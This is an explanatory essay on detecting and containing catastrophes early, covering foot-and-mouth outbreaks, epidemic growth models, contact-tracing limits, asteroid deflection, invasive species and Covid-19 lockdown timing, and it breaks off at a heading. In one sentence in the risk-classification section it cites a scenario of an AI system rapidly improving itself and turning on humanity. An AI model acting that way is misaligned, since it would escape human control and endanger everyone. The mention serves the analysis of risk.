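# Detecting and Containing Emerging Catastrophes While Intervention Is Cheap

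## The argument for catching catastrophes early

Early detection and rapid response is a strategy for dangers that start small and grow, such as epidemics, invasive species and some financial crises. It involves looking for the danger while it is still minor and keeping the means to stop it ready. Britain's 2001 and 2007 outbreaks of foot-and-mouth, a highly infectious disease of cattle, sheep and pigs, show how much can depend on the size of the problem when the response begins.

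In 2001 the foot-and-mouth virus had reached at least 57 farms before anyone reported it, according to *Foot and Mouth Disease* (2005), a review by the UK's National Audit Office. Livestock markets had spread infected animals across at least 16 counties and into three other European countries. The government then took three days to ban the movement of livestock nationwide, and its crisis committee did not meet for 31 days. The disease eventually reached more than 2,000 premises. Culls killed at least six million animals, and the epidemic cost the country about £8 billion.

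Six years later, a farmer in Surrey noticed that his cattle were unwell and called the local animal health office four days later. A laboratory confirmed foot-and-mouth the next afternoon. The government banned livestock movements at once, and the crisis committee met about three hours after the result. This time the disease reached eight premises. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, the official review of the outbreak, put the cost at £47 million for Defra, the responsible department, and £100 million for the livestock industry (Anderson, 2008).

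The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of speed. That part of Surrey has few livestock, which slowed the virus, and the 2007 figures leave out losses beyond farming, which in 2001 fell heavily on tourism. The government also wrongly declared the disease over on 8 September 2007, and a new case appeared within days. We cannot isolate the effect of the fast response by comparing only two outbreaks, but the gap in cost is more than fiftyfold, so speed could still explain a good deal of it even if several other causes contributed.

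The general thesis is that some catastrophes begin as small problems that are far cheaper to stop early than late, so societies should continuously fund the ability to notice and stop them, starting before they appear. The thesis matters most for dangers that might threaten civilisation, which foot-and-mouth does not, but the evidence for it is thinner in those cases.

### Basic terms

A *nascent problem* is a process that could become a catastrophe but has so far done little damage, like the virus on that one Surrey farm. A *global catastrophe* is damage severe and widespread enough to threaten the future of civilisation. The *intervention window* is the period when an available response can still stop the problem at acceptable cost.

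Two delays use up the window for early intervention. The *detection lag* runs from the problem's start to its recognition. In 2007 it was about eight days, from the probable infection of the first cattle on 26 July to the laboratory's result on 3 August. The *response lag* runs from recognition to effective action. For the movement ban, it fell from three days in 2001 to hours in 2007. One reason was a *trigger*, an observable condition, agreed beforehand, that sets off a specified action. After 2001 the government had decided that a confirmed outbreak would lead to an immediate nationwide ban, so nobody had to debate it when the 2007 outbreak was confirmed.

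*Containment* means stopping a problem's growth or spread, whether or not anyone has removed its source. Officials imposed the ban five weeks before investigators concluded that the virus had most likely leaked from drains at Pirbright, a nearby site with a research laboratory and a vaccine factory. *Response capacity* means the people, authority, tools, communications and trust needed to act on a warning. By 9 August, this capacity included 50 vaccination teams and about 300,000 doses, which the government then decided not to use.

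A *false alarm* is a warning of a threat that is absent or would not have become serious. The vet who visited the Surrey farm knew the consequences of a false alarm and hesitated to send samples until a senior colleague insisted. A *warning shot* is a limited harmful event that reveals a larger danger of the same kind. The July 2007 leak at Pirbright was one. The minister made better drains a condition of relicensing the vaccine factory, and when a faulty valve released live virus into the drains again that November, the improved drains contained it.

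### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) include early response in a wider scheme for the most extreme risks. They ask how anything could get bad enough to kill everyone. In an interview published as *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Cotton-Barratt explained that this is a puzzle because people copy and expand what helps them, and regulate or abandon what hurts them, as they did with lead paint. A process that ends up harming billions must somehow have got past that resistance.

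A catastrophe has to get past three layers of defense to cause human extinction. *Prevention* stops a catastrophe from starting. *Response* stops one that has started from becoming global. *Resilience* lets humanity survive and recover if it does. Suppose terrorists want to release an engineered virus. Keeping dangerous pathogens out of their hands is prevention, technology that slows the spread of the virus is response, and self-sufficient refuges beyond the virus's reach are resilience. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances of getting past each layer, which matters when dividing a budget among them.

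The boundaries between the layers are not sharp. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count some work done years ahead as response, provided that it limits damage once damage has begun. A vaccine stockpile would count. Their response layer also includes very late action, taken when the harm is large and obvious to everyone. The thesis about early action concerns only the early part of that layer.

### Large, leverage and cascading risks

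The room for early response depends on how a risk grows. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues ask how much harm has already happened by the time people can first react to actual damage, and how that harm increases from there.

A *large risk* causes global damage from the start. The three authors give the example of a big asteroid impact. Astronomers might spot the asteroid decades ahead, which would be very useful, but the authors do not call this response because no small-scale damage comes first. They class deflecting the asteroid as prevention.

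A *leverage risk* grows enormously in one or a few steps. For example, a faulty warning system could convince a nuclear power that missiles are on their way, and a handful of people could then order a launch that starts a nuclear war. Such risks tend to arise in systems designed to concentrate power or control. They offer few chances to intervene, but blocking a single step can be enough, so it makes sense to find that step beforehand and put the safeguards there.

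The argument for catching catastrophes early best fits *cascading risks*, which grow through many moderate steps, as an epidemic does. If cases double at each step, a thousandfold increase takes about ten steps. Each step is another chance to intervene, but intervening gets harder as cases grow.

Real cases do not always fit neatly into one class. Foot-and-mouth disease cascades from animal to animal, but in 2001 livestock markets gave it something like leverage, spreading the virus across much of England before anyone knew it was there. Sometimes nobody can tell the class in advance. One scenario that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify is an AI system that rapidly improves itself and turns on humanity. They call it a leverage risk if a single algorithmic advance sets it off, but allow that it might be a fast cascade instead. The difference matters for planning, because a response that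 relies on having several chances to intervene is of little use when there is only one.

For cascading risks the three authors make three recommendations:

- Detect damage early, while the catastrophe is still easy to contain.
- Shorten the lag between detection and response, by maintaining the capacity to respond at all times and by having plans that people can carry out at once.
- Make sure that the cascade itself cannot disable the response. Plans for a power cut, for instance, should not exist only on computers.

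That last recommendation, which came from an anonymous reviewer, is easy to agree with and then neglect. The Pirbright site that leaked the virus in 2007 also housed the laboratory testing the samples. The vaccine manufacturer on the site suspended production the day after the first confirmed case. The laboratory kept working, but only because safety inspectors found no reason to close it.

### Five premises

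The recommendations cover how to respond early. The argument that doing so is worth the money and trouble holds only if five claims are all true.

1. Stopping the problem costs much more later.
2. Signs of the problem are available early.
3. Acting on uncertain signs is worth the false alarms.
4. Those who are able to act will do so in time.
5. The means of response will still work, and will remain accountable.

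Waiting is the better policy when delay adds little to costs, because one learns more and pays about the same. With foot-and-mouth, however, costs do rise with delay. Anderson cites a 2005 model, made for Defra by Risk Solutions, in which a small outbreak averages six infected premises and £20 million, and a large one 534 premises and £440 million. The cost per infected farm falls from over £3 million to under £1 million, presumably because a national movement ban is expensive however few farms have the disease. An early response is therefore expensive for the size of the outbreak it deals with, but cheap compared with the total cost of a large outbreak.

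If a problem gives no sign until it is large, money spent looking for it is wasted. A pathogen with a long incubation period, for example, can travel far before anyone falls ill. Signs can also mislead. In Congo in 2026, early tests looked for a more common type of Ebola, and the outbreak ran for about three months before it was officially declared, according to AP's *WHO says Congo’s Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). The people nearest a problem also cannot be relied on to report it. In 2007, farmers reported three of the eight infected premises, and official surveillance found the other five.

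If false alarms are frequent and disruptive enough, responding to all of them does more harm than the catastrophes would have. Even a true alarm can hurt people far from the danger. The 2007 ban came as Scottish and Welsh sheep farmers were bringing lambs down from the hills to market, and they suffered hardship even though neither country had the disease.

Early detection helps only if people with the authority to act respond to the warning. Sometimes the warning never reaches them. Anderson found that there had been many signs of trouble at Pirbright before the leak, but Defra's senior managers did not know of the weaknesses there.

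The argument can fail over the means of response in two ways. The tools may have decayed by the time of the emergency, which makes early warning useless, or nobody may be able to hold their users to account, in which case the emergency powers may become a danger themselves. On both counts, Britain's success in 2007 looks less secure than it does from the headline numbers. Defra's data systems had hardly improved in the six years since an inquiry, also led by Anderson, had condemned them. Its staffing model assumed about 70 dedicated staff for each local control centre, but more than 400 people worked from the single centre in Surrey at the peak, for an outbreak that affected eight premises. As for accountability, the department had shut down a whole country's livestock trade, but by February 2008 its website carried only five of its risk assessments, compared with 16 from the Scottish government.

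The premises also depend on one another. The more steeply costs rise with delay, the more false alarms are worth tolerating. But each false alarm reduces the trust that the next response will need, and officials who have been wrong in public may be slower to act again.

### Prevention, precaution and forecasting

Prevention comes before a problem exists, while early response begins once prevention has failed. In response to the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, Britain banned feeding waste food to pigs, the epidemic's likely origin, and spent more on catching illegal meat at the ports. Being able to respond early is no reason to drop such measures. Some dangers have to be handled almost entirely by prevention because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects, nobody can learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that ends humanity.

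Precaution is a broader idea, roughly that when an activity might do grave harm, uncertainty about the harm is no excuse for failing to restrict it. There are many rival versions, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues decline to endorse any of them. The thesis about early response is less demanding, since it requires emergency action only when there is some sign that a harmful process is under way. Strict precaution might mean keeping no live virus at Pirbright, because the site is so close to farms. Anderson instead suggested that Defra consider a permanent zone of closer surveillance around the site, which would let the research continue and allow another escape to be detected sooner.

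A society can respond early to a danger it did not foresee, so the thesis does not require long-range forecasting either. Good forecasts do help in choosing what to watch for. In the summer of 2007, Defra did not expect foot-and-mouth to return any time soon, but it had a plan for the disease, and livestock movement across the country stopped within hours of the laboratory's result.

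## How the cost of stopping a problem grows with delay

Early response is worth paying for only if stopping a problem costs much more later. That depends on how the problem grows and what it takes to stop it. An epidemic, an asteroid heading for Earth and a spreading mosquito species each have a different cost curve, which shows how much people spend or lose depending on when they act.

### Exponential growth

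A problem grows exponentially when its rate of increase is proportional to its size. Twice as many infected people, for instance, produce twice as many new infections a day. If there are N₀ cases today and the growth rate is r per day, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀e^(rt)

At an exponential growth rate r, the doubling time is ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. If cases double every three days, r is 0.23 per day, and a week's delay multiplies the cases by e^(0.23 × 7), which is about five. Ten cases become 50 after one week, 254 after two and 1,280 after three.

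The multiplier depends on the growth rate and the length of the delay, but not on the number of cases at the start. In this example, the first week of delay adds 40 cases and the third adds about a thousand, yet both multiply the total by five. If more handwashing slows growth so that cases double every six days, a week of delay multiplies the total by only 2.2. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that slowing a cascade is useful when some other measure, such as a vaccine, can eventually stop or reverse the damage.

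Some costs rise more slowly than the case count. Suppose that cases double every three days before strict measures begin and halve every six days afterwards. Each day of delay then adds two days of restrictions, so a week's delay adds about two weeks, while hospital costs go up fivefold. In the foot-and-mouth model that Anderson cites, costs also rise more slowly than the number of infected farms.

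The formula holds only while the growth rate stays constant. The rate falls when people change their behaviour or when few susceptible people remain, so extending the curve for many months would be a mistake. The formula also describes averages, which are a poor guide with only a handful of cases.

### Outbreaks that die out by chance

The first person to catch a new disease might recover before infecting anyone. Let R be the average number of people whom each case infects. If R is below 1, the outbreak always dies out. If R is above 1, it may still die out, and we can calculate the chance of that with a *branching process*, a model in which each case independently produces a random number of new cases.

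Suppose that each case infects others at a constant rate and has the same chance of recovering on any given day, so that infectious periods follow an exponential distribution. When there is one case, the next event is either a recovery, with probability 1/(1 + R), or a new infection, with probability R/(1 + R). Let q be the probability that one case and everyone infected through it eventually recover without starting a lasting epidemic. A recovery ends the outbreak at once. A new infection leaves two cases, and both chains must die out, which has probability q². Therefore

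q = 1/(1 + R) + [R/(1 + R)]q²

This equation has the solutions q = 1 and q = 1/R, and the correct one for R above 1 is 1/R. With n independent cases, the probability that every chain dies out is (1/R)^n. If R = 2, the chain from a single case dies out 50% of the time, but the chains from five cases all die out only about 3% of the time.

*Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* (Hartfield and Alizon, 2013) used this formula to calculate how many cases make an epidemic nearly certain. The chance of extinction falls below c once there are −ln c/ln R cases. For c = 1%, that is seven cases if R = 2 and 21 if R = 1.25. Unless R is very close to 1, the threshold is usually about 5 to 20 cases.

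Officials may know about very few of the infected people. If reports arrive a week late and cases double every three days, officials will have heard of only one or two cases when there are seven. If surveillance also misses nine in ten infections, they will probably have heard of none.

The calculation assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful if they all live in one household. It also assumes plenty of susceptible people and a constant R, which means nobody has started responding to the outbreak. The result is especially sensitive to how much infectiousness varies between people. *A random-walk-based epidemiological model* uses a Poisson distribution for the number of new infections, which fits a disease that everyone spreads equally well. Extinction is far more likely with superspreading, where most people infect nobody and a few infect many. The table gives the odds of extinction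 when R = 2.

| Variation between cases | One case dies out | Five cases all die out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally infectious (Poisson) | 20% | 0.03% |
| Exponential infectious periods | 50% | 3% |
| Superspreading, as with SARS | 84% | 41% |

The SARS row uses a negative binomial distribution with a dispersion parameter of 0.16, the estimate Hartfield and Alizon cite. Ignoring a disease that spreads through superspreading is still unsafe, because the outbreaks that survive grow faster. Singapore's first reported SARS patient infected at least 21 people in 2003.

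Hartfield and Alizon also looked at two escapes of smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham. In 1966 an epidemic was almost certain once about nine people were infected, but doctors did not recognise the disease until around the 45th case. In 1978 they quickly isolated the first patient and the one person that patient had infected, and the outbreak ended, though chance may also have helped. If the 1978 virus spread as the 1966 one did, with R at about 1.6, an outbreak of two cases would have died out by chance at least 39% of the time.

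Covid-19 at UK universities in autumn 2020 provides a rough test of the theory. In *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students*, the share of universities with outbreaks rose with the expected number of infected arrivals, broadly as the model predicts. With an outbreak defined as 200 cases, the fitted chance that a single introduction would die out was 95.8%, so it would take about 16 introductions to make an outbreak more likely than not. With a threshold of 400 cases, it would take about 33.

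Chance extinction strengthens the case for acting early, since a small reduction in R can end a small outbreak. *The impact of digital contact tracing on the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* suggests that it is also a reason to keep some measures in place between outbreaks. Under the exponential assumption, cutting R from 2 to 1.25 raises the probability of extinction after one imported case from 50% to 80%. But an emergency response to a single case with R = 2 would be unnecessary half the time, which matters when counting the cost of false alarms.

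### When cases exceed capacity

Contact tracers find people a patient may have infected and ask them to isolate. They can handle only so many patients at once, and the cost of an outbreak can jump when cases exceed that limit.

Suppose each untraced case infects two other people over three days, but a traced case infects only 0.5 on average. Tracers can handle 100 cases in each three-day round. If there are 140 cases, the 100 traced ones infect 50 people and the other 40 infect 80, so the next round has 130 cases. The following rounds have 110, 70 and 35, and the outbreak fades. If there are 160 cases instead, the next rounds have 170, 190, 230 and 310. The tipping point is 150 cases. Without tracing, an outbreak grows from 140 to 160 cases in about 14 hours.

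More generally, if tracers can handle C cases per round, the tipping point is C(Rᵤ − Rₜ)/(Rᵤ − 1) cases, where Rᵤ and Rₜ are the average numbers of people infected by an untraced and a traced case. This assumes that tracers work as well when overloaded. In practice, a backlog could delay the tracing of every case and lower the tipping point.

Below the tipping point, the main costs are tracers' wages and support for people in isolation, both of which depend on the number of cases. Above it, tracing alone cannot stop the growth, so the authorities need measures that reduce everyone's contacts, such as closing schools and workplaces. A day of closures costs about the same whether the city has 160 cases or 1,600, but more cases require more days. If closures halve the cases every six days, bringing 160 cases back below the tipping point would in principle take less than a day, while 1,280 cases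 would take about 19 days. Even a brief closure of a whole city costs far more than tracing 150 people.

Doubling the number of tracers raises the tipping point from 150 cases to 300, which gives responders only three more days at this rate of growth. Detecting the outbreak three days sooner would help just as much.

Some diseases have no cheap early stage. In Britain, the cost of foot-and-mouth jumps at the first confirmed case, because that case triggers an automatic ban on moving livestock.

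### Asteroid deflection

Delay makes an asteroid harder to deflect, even though it does not multiply. A small push needs time to move it off its collision course, so a later push must be larger.

It usually works best to push along the asteroid's direction of motion. Hibberd and Eubanks (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4*, derive the effect step by step. A change in speed ΔV changes the asteroid's orbital energy, which changes the size of its orbit and therefore the time it takes to circle the Sun. The asteroid then reaches Earth's orbit early or late, and the gap grows with every circuit. For a nearly circular orbit, the fractional change in the asteroid's average angular speed is three times the fractional change in its speed. After a time T, the displacement along the orbit is therefore

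Δx = 3 × ΔV × T

*Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) gives the same rule. Under this rule, the change in speed needed to shift an asteroid by a distance Δx with lead time T is Δx/(3T), so halving the lead time doubles the change needed. Shifting an asteroid by one Earth radius (6,371 km) takes a change of about 0.34 cm per second with 20 years of lead time, 0.67 with ten years and 6.7 with one year.

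Park and Mazanek, in *Mission Functionality for Deflecting Earth-Crossing Asteroids/Comets*, made a fuller calculation that includes Earth's gravity. One of their imaginary asteroids circles the Sun every 1.84 years in an elongated orbit. To make it miss by one Earth radius, a push one orbit before impact would have to change its speed by 2.52 cm per second. The simple rule gives 3.7 cm per second, mostly because it ignores the orbit's elongated shape. Park and Mazanek also found that the required push rises and falls during each orbit, in addition to varying inversely with lead time. It is smallest when the asteroid is closest to the Sun, so waiting a few months for that point can reduce the push needed.

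In 2022 NASA tested this kind of push by crashing its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023), in *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos*, calculated that the crash changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.7 millimetres per second. By the simple rule, an asteroid orbiting the Sun would take about 25 years to shift by one Earth radius after a push of that size.

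Debris flying off Dimorphos made the push roughly 2.2 to 4.9 times as strong as the push from the spacecraft's momentum alone. The range is wide because nobody had measured the asteroid's mass. The European spacecraft Hera reached the asteroids in 2026 and will help determine that mass, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). Narrowing the range matters for planning because doubling the push halves the lead time a given mission needs.

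A small spacecraft can be enough to deflect an asteroid if it launches a few years before the collision. Hibberd and Eubanks studied a hypothetical December 2032 collision between the Moon and 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. They found that for most launch dates from late 2027 through 2028, a spacecraft of tens to hundreds of kilograms would shift the asteroid by 1,000 km.

The change in speed needed to deflect an asteroid can rise suddenly. Apophis, which once seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth, will pass close by in 2029, a date astronomers knew decades ahead, and Earth's gravity will magnify any small difference in its path. *Threat Mitigation*, using estimates made before astronomers ruled out the impact, puts the required change as low as 0.0005 millimetres per second before 2020, about 0.002 by 2027, and about 50 after the 2029 pass. The requirement would grow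 about fourfold by 2027, then about 25,000-fold after the pass.

In *Required deflection impulses as a function of time before impact* (2019), Sarah Greenstreet and colleagues simulated 10,000 asteroids on course to hit Earth. Some needed less than a tenth of the average push to deflect, often because they would first pass close to a planet. But Lu (2019) points out in *Understanding What it Takes to Divert Asteroids* that the easiest asteroids to deflect are also the hardest to identify as threats. The planet's gravity magnifies errors in the predicted path as well as the effect of a push.

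Lead time also limits the choice of tools. According to the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), slow methods, such as using a nearby spacecraft's gravity to pull on the asteroid, usually need decades. Crashing a spacecraft into it takes years to decades, and with very short warning only evacuation and shelter remain. Delay weakens some tools more than others. The deflection from a laser grows with the square of the time it is on, so halving that time cuts the deflection to a quarter.

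### The cost of inaction against invasive species

An invasive species usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then slows down as it runs out of new places to occupy. Ecologists have turned this S-shaped curve into a model of the cost of inaction, the extra money lost by starting control later. They assume that the total damage follows the curve, so yearly damage rises to a peak and then falls. If D is the damage in a given year without control, M is the spending on control and E is the damage prevented by each dollar of it, the total cost that year is

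T = D − (E − 1)M

Control saves money only if E is above 1. The modellers calculate the cost of inaction by comparing total costs when control starts earlier and when it starts later, then adding up the differences over the years.

A model of the cost of delay was fitted to worldwide costs from *Aedes* mosquitoes, which carry dengue and other diseases. Damage records begin in 1921, but the first recorded spending on control is from 1976. In the model, starting control in 1976 instead of 1969 cost about $4.6 billion, and never starting would have cost about $32 billion. Most of that cost builds up quickly. Waiting until about 1974 costs 1% of the $32 billion, and waiting until about 1981 costs half. After the late 1990s, further delay adds little because most of the avoidable damage has already happened.

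The timing of the critical years, 1974 to 1981, depends partly on an assumption about how the damage grew. Those years fall within the first 73 years, for which nearly all the damage figures came from spreading a few totals evenly across many years. The modellers replaced those figures with a series that rises steadily to the same total.

The model may also understate the value of an early start, because it assumes that control begins at the same cost and with the same efficiency however late it starts. In practice, managers can sometimes eradicate a small population, which ends both the damage and the spending, but that chance disappears as the species spreads. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) puts the extra cost of delayed management at about $1.2 trillion for invasive species as a whole.

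### When delay is cheap

Some problems grow by a fixed amount each day. A tank that leaks ten litres a day loses 70 litres for every week the repair is delayed, so the fiftieth week does no more harm than the first unless the leak reaches something valuable.

Other problems stop by themselves. According to *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, when R is below 1, an outbreak that starts from one case has an average size of 1/(1 − R). That is two cases if R = 0.5 and ten if R = 0.9. An animal virus that spreads this poorly between people may still be worth treating, but a late response will not let it become an epidemic unless the virus evolves and pushes R above 1.

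Waiting can save money when tools improve faster than the problem grows. If the problem grows at a rate r and the cost of removing each unit of it falls at a rate g, the total cost of removal changes as e^((r − g)t), which shrinks when g is larger than r. Suppose a problem doubles every two years while the cost per unit halves every year. After two years there is twice as much to remove at a quarter of the price, so the job costs half as much. Any damage done in the meantime offsets some of that saving, or all of it. For an epidemic that doubles every three days, no tool is likely to improve fast enough, although a single breakthrough such as a vaccine might still lower the cost enough to make waiting worthwhile.

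Better technology can also make up for a late start. *Assembled Kinetic Impactor for Deflecting Asteroids* (2020) examines a spacecraft that stays attached to the last stage of its rocket, so that a much heavier object hits the asteroid. Launched ten years before the predicted impact, the combination shifts the asteroid by 399 km, compared with 225 km for an ordinary impactor launched 25 years before. But someone has to develop the better spacecraft before it is needed.

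In other cases, much of the effort required is the same whatever the timing. *Don't Forget To Look Up* (2022) estimates the energy that nuclear explosives would need to break up an asteroid 10 km across. Overcoming the asteroid's own gravity takes 3.54 megatons however early the explosives arrive. Driving the fragments far enough apart to miss Earth takes another 4.07 megatons with a month left before impact, and this energy falls with the square of the time left. Even unlimited time would therefore cut the total only by about half. With a week left, the same relation gives a total of about 78 megatons, about ten times the total for a month. In this case, delay greatly increases the energy needed only in the last few weeks.

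### Working out which curve applies

The cost of delay depends on how fast the problem is growing, whether its growth feeds on itself, and what would eventually stop it. It also depends on what determines the cost of the response, which may be the number of cases, the size of the population or the time that measures stay in force. The cheap tools may stop working beyond some point, such as the limit on contact tracing or the date of a planetary flyby, so planners need to know where that point is and how long the available tools take to prepare.

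It is hard to tell early on how a problem is growing. Suppose that officials count 10 cases one week and 20 the next. The problem might be adding ten cases a week or doubling every week. Ten weeks after the first count, there would be 110 cases if it were adding ten a week and more than 10,000 if it were doubling. Early counts can also exaggerate the growth rate, because outbreaks that happen to grow quickly at first are more likely to survive long enough for anyone to notice them.

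Officials facing a familiar disease can use estimates of R and its variation from earlier outbreaks, and astronomers can often calculate years ahead how the push needed to deflect an asteroid will change with delay. With a new pathogen, the growth rate becomes clear only as cases accumulate, so officials may have to choose a response before they know how much harder the outbreak would be to contain a week later.

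## What outbreaks and biological invasions show about early and late responses

The growth formulas imply that a week's delay can multiply the size of an epidemic several times. Researchers can't rerun an epidemic to check this, so they either simulate an earlier response or compare outbreaks that officials caught at different sizes. Most of the simulations cover the first wave of Covid-19. The comparisons draw on two recent Ebola outbreaks in Congo and records of dozens of attempts to stop invasive weeds.

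### Earlier Covid-19 measures in the United States

*Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) estimates how many cases and deaths the country would have avoided by 3 May 2020 if distancing and other control measures had begun one or two weeks earlier. The model links 3,142 counties through commuting and other travel. The researchers adjusted its transmission rates day by day until it reproduced the reported cases and deaths. They then reran it with the rates from 15 March onwards, when Americans were starting to keep apart, shifted to begin on 8 March or 1 March.

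*COVID-19 Projections*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, reports that starting interventions one week earlier would have avoided 601,667 confirmed cases (53%) and 32,335 deaths (49%). In the New York area, starting one week earlier would have avoided 78% of deaths. Starting two weeks earlier would have avoided 91% of confirmed cases and 59,351 deaths (91%). These published figures differ slightly from the preprint's.

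If acting one week earlier halves deaths and growth is constant, acting two weeks earlier should cut them by about three-quarters. The larger figure of 91% implies that the simulated virus spread much faster in the first week of March than in the second. Perhaps people were already becoming more careful before 15 March, or the model had too few early cases to estimate growth well.

Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the preprint by Pei and colleagues, lists several weaknesses. The model attributes every change in behaviour to government measures, although many people may have decided on their own to stay at home. It also assumes that people would have complied equally well a week or two earlier, when the threat seemed smaller. Because it combines all the measures, it cannot show which ones mattered. Pei and colleagues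 acknowledge that their experiment is idealised and that uncertainty, economic worries and logistics slow real decisions.

The team's projections for the following two months give another reason for caution. In one scenario, officials relaxed the measures on 4 May and began restoring them two weeks later, and deaths rose to a peak of 3,392 a day by 1 July. The actual daily average at that point was below 1,000, probably in part because people stayed more careful than the scenario assumed. If so, the team may also have misjudged voluntary caution in March.

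### England's lockdown

Baroness Hallett, chair of the public inquiry into the UK's handling of the pandemic, concluded in November 2025 that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have come a week earlier. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling shows that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Hallett wrote more cautiously in the *Module 2 Report* that the delay "may have cost lives".

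The number matches the result of an Imperial College London study in the Inquiry's evidence. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, modelled how the virus spread in the community and in care homes. They fitted the model separately to each of England's seven health service regions, using deaths, hospital admissions, test results and surveys of antibodies in blood donors. In the model, locking down a week earlier cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, a difference of 23,000, while locking down a week later raised them to 132,800.

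The 95% credible interval for deaths with the earlier lockdown runs from 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down earlier could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths. In an earlier version of the model, described in *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), the earlier lockdown reduced deaths from 36,700 to 15,700. Between versions, the estimated death toll with the actual lockdown date rose by about a third, while the estimated number of deaths prevented rose only from 21,000 to 23,000.

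*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger effect from a much simpler model. The model makes no assumptions about how long people stay infectious or how many others they infect. It estimates daily growth directly from cases confirmed by hospitals and public health laboratories. New cases grew by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day after the government advised people to keep apart, then shrank by about 4% a day under lockdown. With both measures moved a week earlier, the model gives 74% fewer confirmed cases and about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June.

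Most of that result follows from the first growth rate. At 21% a day, cases multiply by 3.8 in a week, so removing one week of that growth leaves about 26% of the cases. The estimate for deaths is weaker than the estimate for cases because it assumes a fixed share of confirmed cases die. It also includes care homes, where Arnold and colleagues think earlier distancing would have helped less.

In their model, the earlier lockdown also lasts 35 days instead of 69. Each day of 21% growth takes nearly five days to undo when cases shrink by 4% a day, so a week's delay adds about a month of restrictions. If that is roughly right, waiting in mid-March led to both more deaths and a longer loss of freedom in England.

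| Study | Place and period | Change in timing | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | US, to 3 May 2020 | One week earlier | 49% fewer |
| Pei and colleagues | US, to 3 May 2020 | Two weeks earlier | 91% fewer |
| Knock and colleagues | England, to 1 July 2020 | One week earlier | 47% fewer |
| Knock and colleagues | England, to 1 July 2020 | One week later | 173% more |
| Arnold and colleagues | England, to 1 June 2020 | One week earlier | 74% fewer |
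| Arnold and colleagues | England, to 1 June 2020 | Two weeks earlier | 93% fewer |

The agreement among these models is weaker evidence than it seems. They all assume that the measures would have worked equally well earlier, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

Comparisons between countries avoid that assumption, but governments that acted early may also have differed in other ways, such as having better testing or more warning. In a study of 37 wealthy countries that the University of Washington summarised in 2020, Piovani and colleagues estimated that banning mass gatherings and closing schools a week earlier would have cut first-wave mortality by an average of 44%. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found only a modest link between the date of an order and how long cases and deaths took to peak, except in regions that acted especially late, though the time to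 the peak is a poor measure of how many people die.

### What voluntary caution changes

Critics of the Inquiry argue that the British public acted before the government did. An interviewee in spiked's *The Covid inquiry is a waste of time and of £200million* (2025) points to Google's mobility data, which suggest that people had largely stopped going out by the time the lockdown began. The journalist Michael Simmons objects that the leading models assumed only restrictions could bring infections down. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

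Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, makes the most developed version of this case. He found that infections in England were already falling before each of the three national lockdowns (UnHerd, 2025). According to his slides on the University of Edinburgh website, Covid deaths and the number of patients in intensive care had both peaked by 10 April 2020, 18 days after the first lockdown was announced. Deaths from Covid-19 typically came about three weeks or more after infection, so the timing of the peak in deaths suggests that infections peaked before the lockdown.

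Knock and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that only the lockdown consistently brought the average number of people infected by each case below one. Both sides have to infer the number of infections from later data, because Britain tested too few people in March to count infections directly. Wood's method depends on the assumed interval between infection and death. The Imperial model lets transmission change direction only on the dates of major policy changes, which could pull the estimated turning point towards one of those dates. Simmons's criticism is too strong for this model, because the model estimates the size of each change from data, but the choice of dates still favours policy as the explanation.

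If Wood is right, moving the legal order forward by a week would have saved fewer than 23,000 lives. But if people had reduced their contacts a week earlier, for whatever reason, the epidemic would have peaked at a much smaller size and fewer people would have died. The dispute is mainly about how much the government could have influenced when people did so. They were reacting partly to the news from Italy and the rising death toll at home, and official advice might have had less effect in early March.

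On 16 March, the government introduced advisory restrictions, including self-isolation and household quarantine. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Hallett suggests that introducing them sooner might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. Wood's finding also supports this conclusion, which is plausible if the milder steps were already enough to make infections fall. If Arnold and colleagues are right that cases kept growing by 6% a day, those steps alone would have slowed growth to a doubling about every 12 days, and the government would have needed to use the extra time to expand testing and contact tracing.

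Two comparisons give the milder approach some support. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures in autumn 2020 and, according to the Inquiry, avoided a nationwide lockdown that season. Sweden relied on voluntary measures throughout and had one of the lowest excess death rates in western Europe, as UnHerd notes. Neither case shows that waiting is harmless, and both places differ from England in ways that affect how a virus spreads.

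### Deaths prevented or postponed

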